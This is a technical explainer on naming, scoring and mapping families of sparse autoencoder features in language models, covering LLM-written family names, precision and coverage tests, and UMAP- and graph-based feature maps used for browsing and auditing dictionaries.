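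The quality of a description also depends on how strongly the texts it is based on activate the feature. Kopf and colleagues tested this by describing neurons in GPT-2 XL from texts in different ranges of activation. To score a description, they had a language model write ten texts that fit it. The score, called AUC, is the probability that such a text activates the neuron more strongly than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance. Descriptions based on the top 1% of activations scored 0.65 on average, and so did those based on the top quarter. Descriptions based on the lower three quarters scored between 0.53 and 0.56, about the same as descriptions of random sentences (0.54). The cutoff would differ for SAE features, which are inactive on most texts, but very weak activations are a poor basis for a name, though the test of the name should still include them.

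Promoted tokens show how the family affects the model's output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* prompts the language model to treat activating texts as the main evidence and to rely on promoted tokens only when they form a clear pattern. A feature that makes the model write "California" gets a label like "say California". For a family, the useful tokens are those that most members promote, since one member's list can be misleading.

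*ADAG* works with groups of neurons rather than SAE features, and writes one description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs. It averages how strongly each input token drives the group's members and how much the members raise or lower the score of each candidate next token. One model proposes descriptions of these averages, and another tries to predict the averages from a description alone. *ADAG* keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the true averages. Another model then combines the input and output descriptions into a short summary.

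On eight hand-made groups, a human expert's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.779 for inputs and 0.648 for outputs, compared with 0.774 and 0.812 for the language model's. The comparison favors the model because it uses the best of the model's 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. Still, the result suggests that people find it harder to describe a group's effects on the output than the texts that activate the group.

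The outputs can also reverse the meaning of a name. One *ADAG* group has the label "not[southern capitals]" because it lowers the scores of such cities. Without the "not", the label would suggest that the group raises them. Switching the group off for a prompt whose answer is Austin raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%.

An analyst should not tell the model what they hope to find. If the prompt mentions an audit for deception, the model may well name a family about card games "bluffing and deceit". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* similarly requires group names to come from the descriptions of the members and not from the prompt under study.

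### Families that don't fit in one prompt

For a family of 400 features with four texts each, the model would have to read 1,600 texts. The simplest way to reduce this number is to sample the members at random, but a sample of 50 has about a 6% chance of completely missing a subgroup of 20. It is safer to divide the family into 50 subgroups by the same criterion that formed it and take the most central member of each. The analyst can then have the model name the family again from a second sample. If the first name is "medical research" and the second is "court rulings", the family is too mixed for a single name.

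Instead of sampling members, *ADAG* averages over them, which keeps the prompt the same length however many there are. But opposite effects cancel in an average. If half of the members raise the score of "yes" and half lower it, the average is near zero and the description won't mention the word. *ADAG* reduces this risk by using a clustering method that keeps neurons with opposite effects apart.

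Another option is to summarize in stages. A model summarizes each subgroup of about 20 features, then summarizes the summaries, and so on up the hierarchy. Every stage loses some content, and rare subjects are likely to disappear first. If each stage keeps 80% of the content below it, only 51% remains after three stages.

Three precautions help. The analyst should pass each summary to the next level with its feature count and list of exceptions, so that the model doesn't give a subgroup of three features the same weight as one of 60. Each prompt should also include a few original texts from every branch, because a model given only summaries can't detect errors in them. Finally, the analyst should score the top summary on texts that activate the original features, because comparing it with the summaries one level down would miss everything lost at earlier stages.

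Names also become vaguer toward the top. "Vaccines", "hospital records" and "court procedure" may have no common name more specific than "institutions". In that case, showing the three lower names is better than inventing a fourth.

### Naming several families at once

A model given one family at a time can't identify the details that distinguish that family from the others, so it could name ten different families of programming features "computer code". Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a contrastive prompt, which presents several clusters together and asks for names that distinguish them.

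Their clusters consist of texts, not features. They record which SAE features are active anywhere in each text, compute the Jaccard similarity between texts and apply spectral clustering. For each cluster, the prompt lists five features that are much more frequent inside the cluster than outside it, and the five texts most similar to the rest of the cluster. The model must give every cluster a different label and focus on what makes it unique rather than on common themes. It may quote a phrase only if the phrase clearly defines the cluster. If a cluster has no clear subject, the model should answer "UNCLEAR".

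For feature families, the prompt should contain labels and texts sampled across the members instead of distinctive features and central texts. Hundreds of families won't fit in one prompt, so the analyst has to work in batches, each with a family and perhaps ten of its nearest neighbors. The batches should not be random, because "medicine" would seem like a distinctive name for a vaccine family if the others were about cooking and law. Afterward, the analyst should compare the embeddings of all the names, because similar families in different batches may have been given similar names.

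Jiang and colleagues tested the names by giving a language model only the cluster descriptions and having it assign each text to one of them. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its texts that the model assigns back to it. The table shows some of the names from clusterings with 50 clusters, where random assignment would place about 2% of the texts correctly.

| Texts | Name of the cluster | Accuracy |
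|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | Recommending films similar to specific video games | 100% |
| Chatbot prompts | Writing Python scripts for specific tasks | 53% |
| Chatbot prompts | Single-topic prompts | 9% |
| Chatbot prompts | Simple "What is the capital of" questions | 0% |
| The Pile | Extremely Brief and Ambiguous User Inputs | 33% |
| The Pile | Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input | 0% |

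The name "Single-topic prompts" fails because it describes almost any prompt, so the texts go to clusters with more specific names. The last two rows come from the same clustering. Their names differ, as the naming prompt requires, but mean nearly the same thing. Asking for distinct names can therefore hide that two groups are hard to tell apart, and merging them may be better than looking for a difference.

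The cluster about capitals is more puzzling, because its name is specific and yet none of its texts were assigned to it. The name may fit the five central texts but not the rest of the cluster, or another cluster's name may fit the same texts better. The analyst can distinguish these cases by checking which names the texts were assigned to. Accuracy also counts only a cluster's own texts, so a name that is assigned texts from many other clusters can still score well. The analyst should therefore also compute the share of texts assigned to a name that came from its cluster.

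### Scoring a summary

The detection score for single features extends to families once the analyst defines when a family counts as active, usually whenever any member is active. The language model then makes its predictions from the family summary instead of a feature's label.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* applies this test to groups in 15 graphs. For each group, one model described the members and another combined those descriptions into one. In the text test, a judge had to pick out the five of ten texts that activate a member of the group. In the feature test, it had to pick out the one member from ten feature descriptions. The wrong answers came from features in the same graph that belonged to no group.

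| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Made by the model from the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Made by the model from all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The human and model groups have almost the same text scores. The large gap in the feature test may come from the wrong options shown to the judge. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so the features they left over probably included some that would have fitted a group. The model's full run grouped about 208, which left fewer such features to confuse the judge.

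All the text scores come from a test in which half of the texts are correct answers, but most families are active on a much smaller share of ordinary text. Let $r$ be the share of activating texts that the model identifies, $a$ its false-alarm rate on the other texts, and $\pi$ the share of all texts that activate the family. The precision, which is the share of positive predictions that are correct, is then

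$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a summary lets the model identify 90% of the activating texts, with false alarms on 5% of the others. On a balanced test, the precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or 95%. But if the family is active on only 2% of texts, then among 10,000 texts the model finds 180 of the 200 that activate the family and raises 490 false alarms among the other 9,800. The precision with the same summary is now 180 / 670, or 27%, so almost three out of four texts the model flags don't activate the family.

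The same calculation applies to the 83.2% in the table. If the judge always picks five texts, 83.2% correct means a false-alarm rate of 16.8%. At that rate, the precision for a group that is active on 2% of texts would be only 9%. It would probably be higher on ordinary text, because texts from the same graph are harder to rule out than random ones. The F1 scores that O'Neill and colleagues reported for family descriptions also depend on the mixture of texts in the test.

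The analyst can measure $r$ on activating texts and $a$ on random inactive ones, take $\pi$ from the SAE's activations on a large corpus, and apply the formula, instead of testing on thousands of texts in their natural proportions. The number of inactive texts matters most. A precision of 90% in the example would require the false-alarm rate to fall from 5% to 0.2%. A test with 20 inactive texts can't establish a rate that low, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. With 1,000 inactive texts and no false alarms, the upper limit is about 0.3%.

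Large families have the opposite problem. If each member is active on 2% of texts, independently of the others, a family of ten is active on 18% of texts and a family of 100 on 87%. A model that always predicts "active" would then have an F1 of 0.93 for the larger family, even with a summary as uninformative as "English text". Real members overlap, which lowers these figures, but every score should still be reported with this baseline. Using shorter texts, raising the activation threshold, or requiring at least two active members can reduce how often a family counts as active.

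The texts in the test must differ from those in the naming prompt. A stricter version, similar to the caption test of Cao and colleagues, also leaves half of the family's features out of the prompt. The analyst tests the name on those features, so a name that merely lists the ones in the prompt will fail.

### Coverage of each member

A summary can score well overall even if it doesn't describe one of the family's members at all. Measuring each member's coverage makes it possible to detect this. A member's coverage is the share of the texts activating it that the model predicts as active when given only the family summary. The table shows coverage for the hypothetical immunity family with the summary "the immune system, infections and vaccines", assuming that each text activates only one member.

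| Member | Activating texts | Predicted as active | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Influenza | 300 | 291 | 97% |
| Antibodies | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| Immunosuppression | 100 | 93 | 93% |
| Legal immunity | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Whole family | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

The summary covers 92.5% of the family's texts but almost none of those about legal immunity. The average coverage across the five members is 79%, which gives some warning, but the lowest member's coverage is the most informative because it shows which member the summary leaves out.

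Low coverage of a feature has several possible causes. The feature may not belong in the family, and then its decoder similarity or co-activation with the other members will often be low too. The summary may be too narrow to cover a feature that does belong. Or the texts that activate the feature may have no recognizable subject, so no summary could cover them. A low detection score for the feature's own label helps to identify this last case.

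### Names that are too broad

The easiest way to cover every member of a family is to choose a name broad enough to fit almost any feature. Kopf and colleagues collected 300 feature descriptions for GPT-2 XL, grouped them into 50 clusters by k-means, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro name the clusters. They did the same for GPT-2 Small. Some names are informative, such as "Legal and Administrative Affairs", but others are vague, such as "Miscellaneous" and "Diverse Inquiries and Services". The cluster with the last name includes descriptions of cute promotional products, city neighborhoods and French lessons.

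Kopf and colleagues marked a cluster "N/A" when the model produced no concise name, which happened for four of the 20 GPT-2 XL clusters they list. They consider the names interpretable and useful for reducing the number of descriptions a person has to read. A name like "Miscellaneous" reduces the reading but doesn't help a person decide whether to open the cluster.

The false alarm rate shows whether a name is too broad. Measuring it on random texts exposes the broadest names, but "medicine" would still pass as the name of a vaccine family because most random texts aren't about medicine. The analyst should therefore also measure false alarms on texts that activate the nearest other families. If the rate is 1% on random texts and 60% on texts about surgery and nutrition, the name describes the wider subject rather than the family.

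Rules in the prompt can prevent some of these names. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* limits names to five words, specifies everyday vocabulary and discourages empty words such as "concept", "topic" and "pattern". Under its rules, the name should also include any place or person that recurs in the members' descriptions. Even with these rules, the names for arithmetic prompts were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found.

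### Names that fit only the majority

"Vaccines" would be too narrow a name for the immunity family, even though it fits the most frequent member. Names this narrow usually result from sampling texts in proportion to frequency, or from choosing only the most central features. A contrastive prompt can also produce them, because the detail that best separates a family from its neighbors may belong to only a few of its members.

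To check the summary, the analyst gives the model only the members with low coverage and asks it to name them. If the model returns "legal immunity", the summary needs an exception or the family needs to be split. A broader name such as "immunity" would fit every member, but a reader would not expect a family with that name to include court cases.

Splitting a family can produce a few sharper descriptions and many poor ones. Kopf and colleagues divided each neuron's activating texts into different numbers of clusters and described each cluster. With one cluster, the description had an average AUC of 0.75. With ten, the best description reached 0.88, but the average fell to 0.61. If a family splits into one well-described part and several vague ones, it may be better to leave it whole and list its exceptions.

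### Unity invented for random groups

The most serious failure is when the model gives a convincing name to features that have nothing in common. To detect this, the analyst can name and score the matched random groups from the previous section in the same way as the real families. It is best to mix both kinds of group in the same prompts so that the model can't treat them differently.

The results that matter are how often the model answers "UNCLEAR" for random groups and how well its names score. If it confidently names 40 of 50 random groups, a name for a real family means very little. The real family's score should be clearly above the range of the random groups' scores, not just above chance.

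In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, descriptions of random groups scored 22.1% on the feature test, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing. A likely explanation is that a description of unrelated features can still mention several of them, and the judge can recognize those. Holding back some of the members would remove this advantage.

Choosing the best of several names raises the random scores further. Kopf and colleagues ran two controls on their neuron descriptions, each with five descriptions per neuron.

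| Descriptions | Average AUC | AUC of the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| From the neuron's activating texts | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| From random sentences | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Descriptions of other neurons score close to chance on average, as expected. But the best of five such descriptions scores 0.65, the same as the average description of the correct neuron. If an analyst generates five or 20 names for each family and keeps the best, the random groups must get the same number of attempts. Scoring the chosen name again on new texts also helps, because part of its lead over the other candidates will be luck.

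The AUC of an SAE feature's description can depend on how ties are counted. Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.43 for their descriptions of Gemma features, which is below chance. Their published formula counts a tie between two texts as a failure. An SAE feature has an activation of zero on many texts, so ties could explain part of this result. Counting each tie as half a success would give uninformative descriptions an AUC of 0.5.

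### A record for each family

Each family should have a record of its name, scope, exceptions and scores, so that readers can judge how much to trust the name. The example below is a record for the hypothetical immunity family from earlier.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Immune system and vaccines |
| Scope | Texts about infections, antibodies, vaccination and suppressed immunity |
| Exceptions | Legal immunity (coverage 10%) |
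| Members and criterion | Five features, decoder cosine with single linkage |
| Frequency | Active on 2% of 256-token blocks of web text |
| Activating texts identified | 92.5% |
| False alarms | 0.5% on random texts, 12% on texts from the nearest families |
| Precision at the natural frequency | 79% |
| Matched random groups | 55% to 64% balanced accuracy, compared with 96% for this family |
| Naming model and prompt | Model version, date and full prompt |

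The exceptions should appear wherever the name does, because few readers will open the full record. The record should give the corpus and text length alongside the frequency, since the precision depends on both. The last entry lets someone else repeat the naming with another model. If two models give names with the same meaning, the name probably reflects the texts rather than one model's tendencies.

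Some families will have no name that passes. Their records can then contain "UNCLEAR" and the labels of a few members. A reader who searches for one of those features will still find it, and won't skip the family because of a misleading name.

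## Drawing features on a two-dimensional map

A list of a few hundred family names is long and does not show which families are related. Many projects therefore draw features as points on a plane, with similar features close together. The vectors being mapped, whether decoder directions or label embeddings, have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a flat map cannot preserve all the distances between them. Most published maps use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection; McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018).

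### How UMAP places the points

UMAP first finds each feature's $k$ nearest neighbors in the original space. For decoder directions, the distance $d(i,j)$ is usually one minus the cosine. It then gives the link from feature $i$ to its neighbor $j$ a weight:

$$p_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(i,j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from feature $i$ to its nearest neighbor, so the nearest neighbor always has a weight of 1. UMAP sets $\sigma_i$ so that the feature's weights add up to $\log_2 k$.

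Suppose $k$ is 4 and a feature's nearest neighbors have cosines of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 with it. The weights must add up to 2, so they are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. An isolated feature whose nearest neighbors have cosines of only 0.20, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.08 gets the same weights. McInnes and colleagues rescale distances this way because they assume in their theory that the data lie evenly on a curved surface. The drawback is that UMAP treats a feature with close relatives the same as a feature with none.

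Feature $i$ may have $j$ among its nearest neighbors when $j$ does not have $i$ among its own, so UMAP combines the weights of the two directions:

$$w_{ij} = p_{j|i} + p_{i|j} - p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$$

Two weights of 0.5 become 0.75, while a weight that exists in only one direction stays as it is. UMAP then gives each feature a position $y_i$ on the plane and defines the similarity of two positions as

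$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\|y_i - y_j\|^{2b}}$$

with two constants $a$ and $b$ that control how quickly similarity falls with distance. It moves the points to minimize the cross-entropy between the graph and the drawing:

$$\sum_{i<j} \left[ w_{ij}\ln\frac{w_{ij}}{q_{ij}} + (1-w_{ij})\ln\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}} \right]$$

The left-hand term pulls linked features together, and the right-hand term pushes unlinked ones apart. Computing the repulsion between all pairs of features would be slow, so the algorithm pushes each feature away from a few others chosen at random. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) discuss this shortcut, called negative sampling, in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*.

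### The main settings, and how t-SNE differs

The number of neighbors, $k$, determines the scale of the structure on the map. A small $k$ tends to break the map into many islands, while a large $k$ merges them into islands that cover broader subjects. A common choice is 15, but in a family of three, each feature has only two relatives, so most of its 15 links lead to features outside the family.

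The minimum distance determines how tightly points can pack together. UMAP derives $a$ and $b$ from it, so it changes how the clusters look but not the underlying graph. The analyst also chooses the distance measure and the number of dimensions, which can be two for a drawing or more for clustering. The layout depends on random choices, so it is worth drawing the map several times before interpreting a pattern.

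An older method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding), turns the distances from each feature into probabilities that add up to 1. It also turns positions on the plane into probabilities, then minimizes the KL divergence between the two sets. Its perplexity setting serves the same purpose as $k$. When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, UMAP's similarity curve has the same shape as t-SNE's, but UMAP does not require the similarities on the plane to add up to a fixed total, which saves computation on large datasets. Li and colleagues used t-SNE for their picture of the lobes.

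McInnes and colleagues write that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) makes the same claim without the "arguably". However, UMAP's standard implementation starts from a layout computed from the whole graph, so part of any advantage may come from the starting positions rather than from how UMAP moves the points.

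### What can be read from the picture

Two features that lie side by side on the map are probably near neighbors in the original space. But at most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while 16 mutually perpendicular decoder directions are all equally far apart. UMAP therefore has to draw some of the 16 closer together than others, and the map doesn't show that these differences are arbitrary.

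The positions of isolated features are especially misleading. In the HDBSCAN study of Gemma 2 2B, more than 90% of the features in each layer belonged to no cluster. UMAP would still link each of these features to its nearest neighbor with a weight of 1, even if the cosine similarity between the two were no higher than chance. The map can therefore place a feature next to a family it is barely related to.

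The distance between two clusters means very little. With $a$ and $b$ equal to 1, an unlinked pair of features adds 0.69 to the loss at a distance of 1, about 0.010 at a distance of 10 and 0.0025 at a distance of 20. Once two clusters are far apart, doubling the gap hardly changes the loss, so the final gap depends heavily on the starting positions and the random sampling. A map that places medicine closer to law than to cooking is therefore not good evidence that medicine is more closely related to law.

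The size and density of a cluster on the map are also unreliable. UMAP rescales the distances before it draws the map, which removes most differences in density, and the minimum distance setting then determines how tightly the points pack. As a result, UMAP may draw a family of near-duplicates and a loose group of topics as equally compact. Ghojogh and colleagues describe DensMAP, a variant designed to preserve density.

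There is little published evidence of such distortion in feature maps. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* shows three Gemma features about music albums, two of which are each other's true nearest neighbors but not in the UMAP view. In the model's middle layers, UMAP also showed two large clusters where a graph of the same features showed several smaller ones. The team chose these examples to introduce an alternative to UMAP, so they confirm that distortion happens but don't show how often.

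An analyst can measure the distortion by taking each feature's ten nearest neighbors on the map and counting how many are also among its ten nearest in the original space. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a random map would average about 0.006 matches per feature. An average of three would be far above chance, but seven of a feature's ten nearest neighbors on the map would still be wrong on average. For a browsing tool, it is safer to compute a selected feature's neighbors in the original space and highlight them wherever they lie on the map.

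### Clustering before drawing

Because of these distortions, features should be grouped by their original vectors rather than by their positions on the two-dimensional map. The analyst can then color the points by family. If one color appears in three separate places, the reader can see that the map separates features that the clustering put together. Clustering the points by map position would hide this mismatch, because each family would form a single patch.

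For the feature map in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to reduce the decoder vectors from 512 dimensions to ten, grouped the results into families with HDBSCAN using a minimum family size of three, and drew the map with a separate two-dimensional UMAP. Ten dimensions leave much more room than two. Using UMAP first can also help HDBSCAN, because it pulls linked features together and evens out the density.

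The same property can produce families that the original vectors don't support. In the earlier example, the isolated feature had the same weights as the one with close relatives, so HDBSCAN can no longer use those weights to determine which of the two should count as noise. The earlier checks can expose such families if the average cosine between members is computed in the original space and the rerun on random vectors includes the UMAP step.

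### From one small model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Later maps follow the basic form set by Bricken and colleagues. Their map combines two dictionaries for the same one-layer language model, with 512 and 4,096 features, so a reader can find a broad feature among its narrower versions. They used 15 neighbors, cosine distance and a minimum distance of 0.05. A second map adds a dictionary of 16,384 features and lowers the minimum distance to 0.01. This lower setting alone may make its clusters look tighter.

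The second map shows tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and many other specific contexts. Bricken and colleagues take this to confirm that similar features have similar decoder directions. They suspect this is mainly because similar features have similar effects on the output, as with the base64 features that promote mostly the same next tokens. If so, closeness on a map of decoder directions partly reflects how features affect the output, not only which texts activate them.

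They also used a one-dimensional UMAP of the cluster centers and the unclustered features to order the list of features beside the map, so neighbors in the list tend to be related.

To show feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues drew a graph with explicit links instead of relying on position. To compare two features, they took the cosine similarity of their activations over the tokens where one is active, did the same for the tokens where the other is active, and kept the higher value. They linked pairs above about 0.4, a threshold that kept the graph small enough to draw. The graph starts from three features for technical text in the smallest dictionary and follows them into the larger ones. Features merged as well as split, so the refinement did not form a tree. Merging would be easy to miss on a UMAP map, where a feature with two parents has only one position.

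Templeton and colleagues extended the approach to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, by examining the neighborhoods of chosen features. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity of decoder vectors, across all three of their dictionaries together. An interactive UMAP lets readers explore other neighborhoods.

Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, lie near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County are further away, and features for tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The neighborhood also contains a group of earthquake features from the two larger dictionaries, but the smallest dictionary has no counterpart to them nearby. A joint map can therefore show concepts that a smaller dictionary lacks, as well as concepts that a larger one splits into several features.

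On the map of the immunology neighborhood, the clusters go from weakened immunity toward specific diseases and organs involved in the immune response in one direction, and toward antibodies and vaccines in another. The neighborhood of a feature for inner conflict has regions with different themes but no clean clusters. Features for balancing tradeoffs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and relatively far from those for reluctance and guilt. An algorithm that assigns every feature to one family would have to draw boundaries here that aren't present in the geometry.

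Templeton and colleagues conclude that the distance between decoder vectors corresponds roughly to how related the concepts are. The three neighborhoods support this, but the team chose them, identified their themes by eye, and did not measure how often unrelated features appear in a neighborhood. The team also describes exploration at this scale as an unsolved problem.

### Google's map with named clusters

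Readers of the two Anthropic maps largely have to work out for themselves what a region is about. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) added names for whole clusters. Its map, from Google's PAIR research group, shows 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Hierarchical clustering determines the colors, and a language model wrote the cluster names. Readers can search for a feature or hover over a dot to see its label.

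Hussein and colleagues observe that many features concern programming and code, and suggest that this reflects the training data. The number of these features is better evidence for this than the area they cover on the map, because the area depends on UMAP's settings. But the number is still uncertain evidence, because feature splitting can produce many narrow features for one subject.

The paper does not specify whether UMAP was given the decoder directions or embeddings of the labels, so it is unclear whether neighboring features have similar effects on the model or just similarly worded labels. It also reports no test of the cluster names or of the map's accuracy. Even so, the names make a map of this size much easier to start exploring, and an analyst could add the scores and exceptions from each family's record.

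### Families that rotate into one another

All of these maps depend on how they measure similarity, and Gorton (2024) changed that measure in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*. She studied InceptionV1, an image model with well-known families of features. In one family, the features detect curves at different orientations. A person would group these features at once, but their decoder directions can be far apart because their orientations differ.

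A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several related sets of activations at once. Gorton's version takes the model's activations for an ordinary image and reconstructs the activations for 32 versions of it (16 rotations, each with and without a flip). Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rearranging the blocks in the right order has the same effect as rotating or flipping the feature.

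She then defined the similarity of two features as the highest cosine they reach under any of the 32 rearrangements $g$:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g}\ \cos(d_i,\ g(d_j))$$

In a simplified case with four rotations and one number per block, one curve feature might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and another (0, 1, 0, 0). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, but shifting the second by one block makes them identical, so $S$ is 1. Gorton converted these similarities into distances, used UMAP to place the features in four dimensions, and then used UMAP again to draw them in two.

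The map has distinct clusters that largely match the families other researchers had described by hand. In one cluster, features for corners and small indentations range gradually from sharp angles to soft curves. Gorton compared this with a map of an ordinary SAE for the same layer. That map also had meaningful structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but less distinct boundaries between families.

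Gorton compared the maps by eye. The clearer map differed from the other in both its dictionary, which was trained on rotated images, and its similarity measure, which ignored rotation. The measure alone might explain much of the improvement, because it gives a high score to two features that detect the same curve at different angles. An appendix describes an earlier approach that could separate the two explanations. It records how an ordinary SAE's features respond to every rotated and flipped version of each image, then compares the features under those same rotations and flips. She does not report results for it.

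A map of a language model's features can place the members of a family near each other only if the similarity measure reflects how they are related. Text has no obvious counterpart to rotating an image, so it is an open question which transformations would serve the same purpose.

### Moving through levels with HUMAP

Even with a good measure, tens of thousands of dots on one plane overlap. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents Concept Explorer, a tool that deals with this by showing a small selection of features first and revealing the rest on request. It uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP introduced in *HUMAP* (Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues, 2021).

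HUMAP starts with the same neighbor weights as UMAP and turns them into the probabilities of a random walk. A walker on feature $i$ moves to its neighbor $j$ with probability

$$T_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}}{\sum_{m} p_{im}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the weight of the link and the sum runs over the neighbors of $i$. With the weights from the earlier example, the walker moves to the four neighbors with probabilities of 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08. After many short walks, the most visited features become landmarks, and only these appear on the next level up. Walks also assign each landmark a region of influence, which is the set of lower-level features it represents.

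HUMAP places landmarks closer together when the neighborhoods they represent overlap more. If two landmarks share 30 features and the largest overlap in the table is 60, their distance is 1 − 30/60 = 0.5. The algorithm can then repeat the whole procedure on the landmarks to build a higher level.

When a user opens a region, HUMAP starts the new drawing from the landmarks' existing positions. Marcílio-Jr and colleagues designed it this way because an earlier hierarchical method computed each level from scratch, so a cluster could move to a different part of the screen. They report that HUMAP outperformed other hierarchical methods, but this result is about the projection method, not how well people can find SAE features with it.

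Concept Explorer applies HUMAP to the labels of 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. GPT-5 mini wrote each label from the 16 texts that activated the feature most strongly, and an embedding model turned the labels into vectors. On the resulting map, each dot's area shows the size of its region of influence. A user can select a dot to read its label and texts, or open its region to see the features below it.

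In one example, a landmark for symbols represents 20 features. Opening its region splits them into programming tokens, list separators, and a group of placeholders and code annotations. In another, the team found a rare feature for dashes and list markers inside a large punctuation cluster, where a single crowded map would hide it.

The symbol example may also contain an artifact of the labeling prompt, which put each activating token between double angle brackets. Some labels describe those brackets as if they belonged to the text, and the placeholder group on the map includes the same brackets, so labeling may have created part of that group. The prompt also required every label to begin with "This neuron captures". This shared opening matters less for UMAP than for a fixed cosine threshold, because UMAP's rescaling removes much of the similarity that all labels share.

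To find rare concepts, the paper suggests looking for dots far from any dense group and for landmarks with small regions. A dot's position is weak evidence, since UMAP can draw an isolated feature beside an unrelated family. A small region shows that few other labels resemble the landmark's label, but the feature may still be active on many texts. The random walk can also leave isolated features out of the overview. If a feature is not a near neighbor of any other feature, the walk never reaches it from another feature, so it is unlikely to become a landmark.

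The only evaluation of Concept Explorer is the team's own exploration of SmolLM2. It includes no user study, no comparison with a plain list and no measure of how well the levels preserve the original neighbors.

### A graph of overlapping groups

SAE Semantic Explorer, the tool from *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, reduces clutter by showing only features whose labels match a set of concepts. It draws these features as a UMAP map and as a graph built with ball mapper, a method from topological data analysis, which studies the overall shape of data.

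Ball mapper picks features as centers and draws a ball of fixed radius around each in the original space, until every feature lies in at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. Suppose one ball contains features for sugar, honey and cake, and another contains honey, bee and wasp. The shared honey feature links the two nodes, whereas k-means would have to assign honey to a single cluster.

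The tool estimates a radius from the distances between all pairs of features. It then reduces the radius in steps of 10% until no node exceeds a maximum size, usually five features. The user can place each node at the average UMAP position of its features, which makes the two views easy to compare, or choose a clearer layout. Either way, the links come from the original space, so a misleading position does not change them.

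The team tried the tool on about 65,000 features from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, using two sets of concepts. One has 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, and the other has 1,683 academic subjects. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in early layers and more clearly separated in later ones. One node on the boundary between food and animals contained sugar, honey and bee. A search for "fox" consistently found features for Fox News, with a wolf feature as the nearest neighbor, which seems to combine two meanings of the word.

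The graph also contains a path from mathematics to computer science through overlapping balls. Like single linkage, such paths can connect distant features. If each ball has a radius of 20 degrees, the centers of two linked balls can be 40 degrees apart, and three links can join directions 120 degrees apart. The path shows that intermediate features exist, but not that its two ends are similar. A smaller radius would break some links, so the analyst should check which paths remain when the radius changes.

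As with Concept Explorer, the evidence is examples the team selected, without a user study or a score for how well the graph preserves neighborhoods. The team acknowledges that the results depend on the quality of the feature labels. A feature with a poor label may never appear in either view, and a feature that matches none of the chosen concepts will not appear, however important it is to the model.

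## Family maps and feature lists in browsing and auditing

Some people use a feature dictionary to survey what it contains, while others want to find the features related to a particular concern, such as deception. Auditors, who check a model for hidden or unintended behavior, may also be looking for a problem that nobody has named yet. The simpler alternatives to a family map for these jobs are a list of features ranked by some score, a text search over the labels, and a list of the features active on chosen prompts.

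### Three jobs and four tools

Families are best suited to surveying a dictionary. A search needs a query, and a list of active features covers only the chosen prompts, which is why *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* calls the usual methods "local and query-driven". A ranked list covers the whole dictionary, but its order depends on the score used. A list ranked by frequency starts with features that are active nearly everywhere and may have no clear meaning.

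A random sample of labels is a stronger alternative to the map because it shows roughly what share of the features each subject has. If a tenth of the features concern code, about 30 of 300 random labels will too, whereas the share of families about code depends on how finely the clustering divided the subject. Families are better for finding small subjects. A subject with 40 features in a dictionary of 16,384 has a 48% chance of being absent from a sample of 300, but it should appear among the families if the clustering and naming both worked.

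When the concern is already known, searching the feature labels is the natural first step and takes seconds. The search misses features whose labels are wrong or use unexpected words. For example, a search for "deception" may not find a feature labeled "planning a surprise party".

An auditor can use prompts to find such a feature without its label. The auditor collects deceptive and honest texts, records which features are active on each, and ranks the features by the difference in how often they are active on the two kinds. Small differences are weak evidence. With 50 texts of each kind, a feature active on 10% of texts would show a difference of about 6 percentage points by chance, and the largest chance difference among 16,384 such features would be about 24 points. Families are useful once either method has found a feature, because its family may contain others on the same subject.

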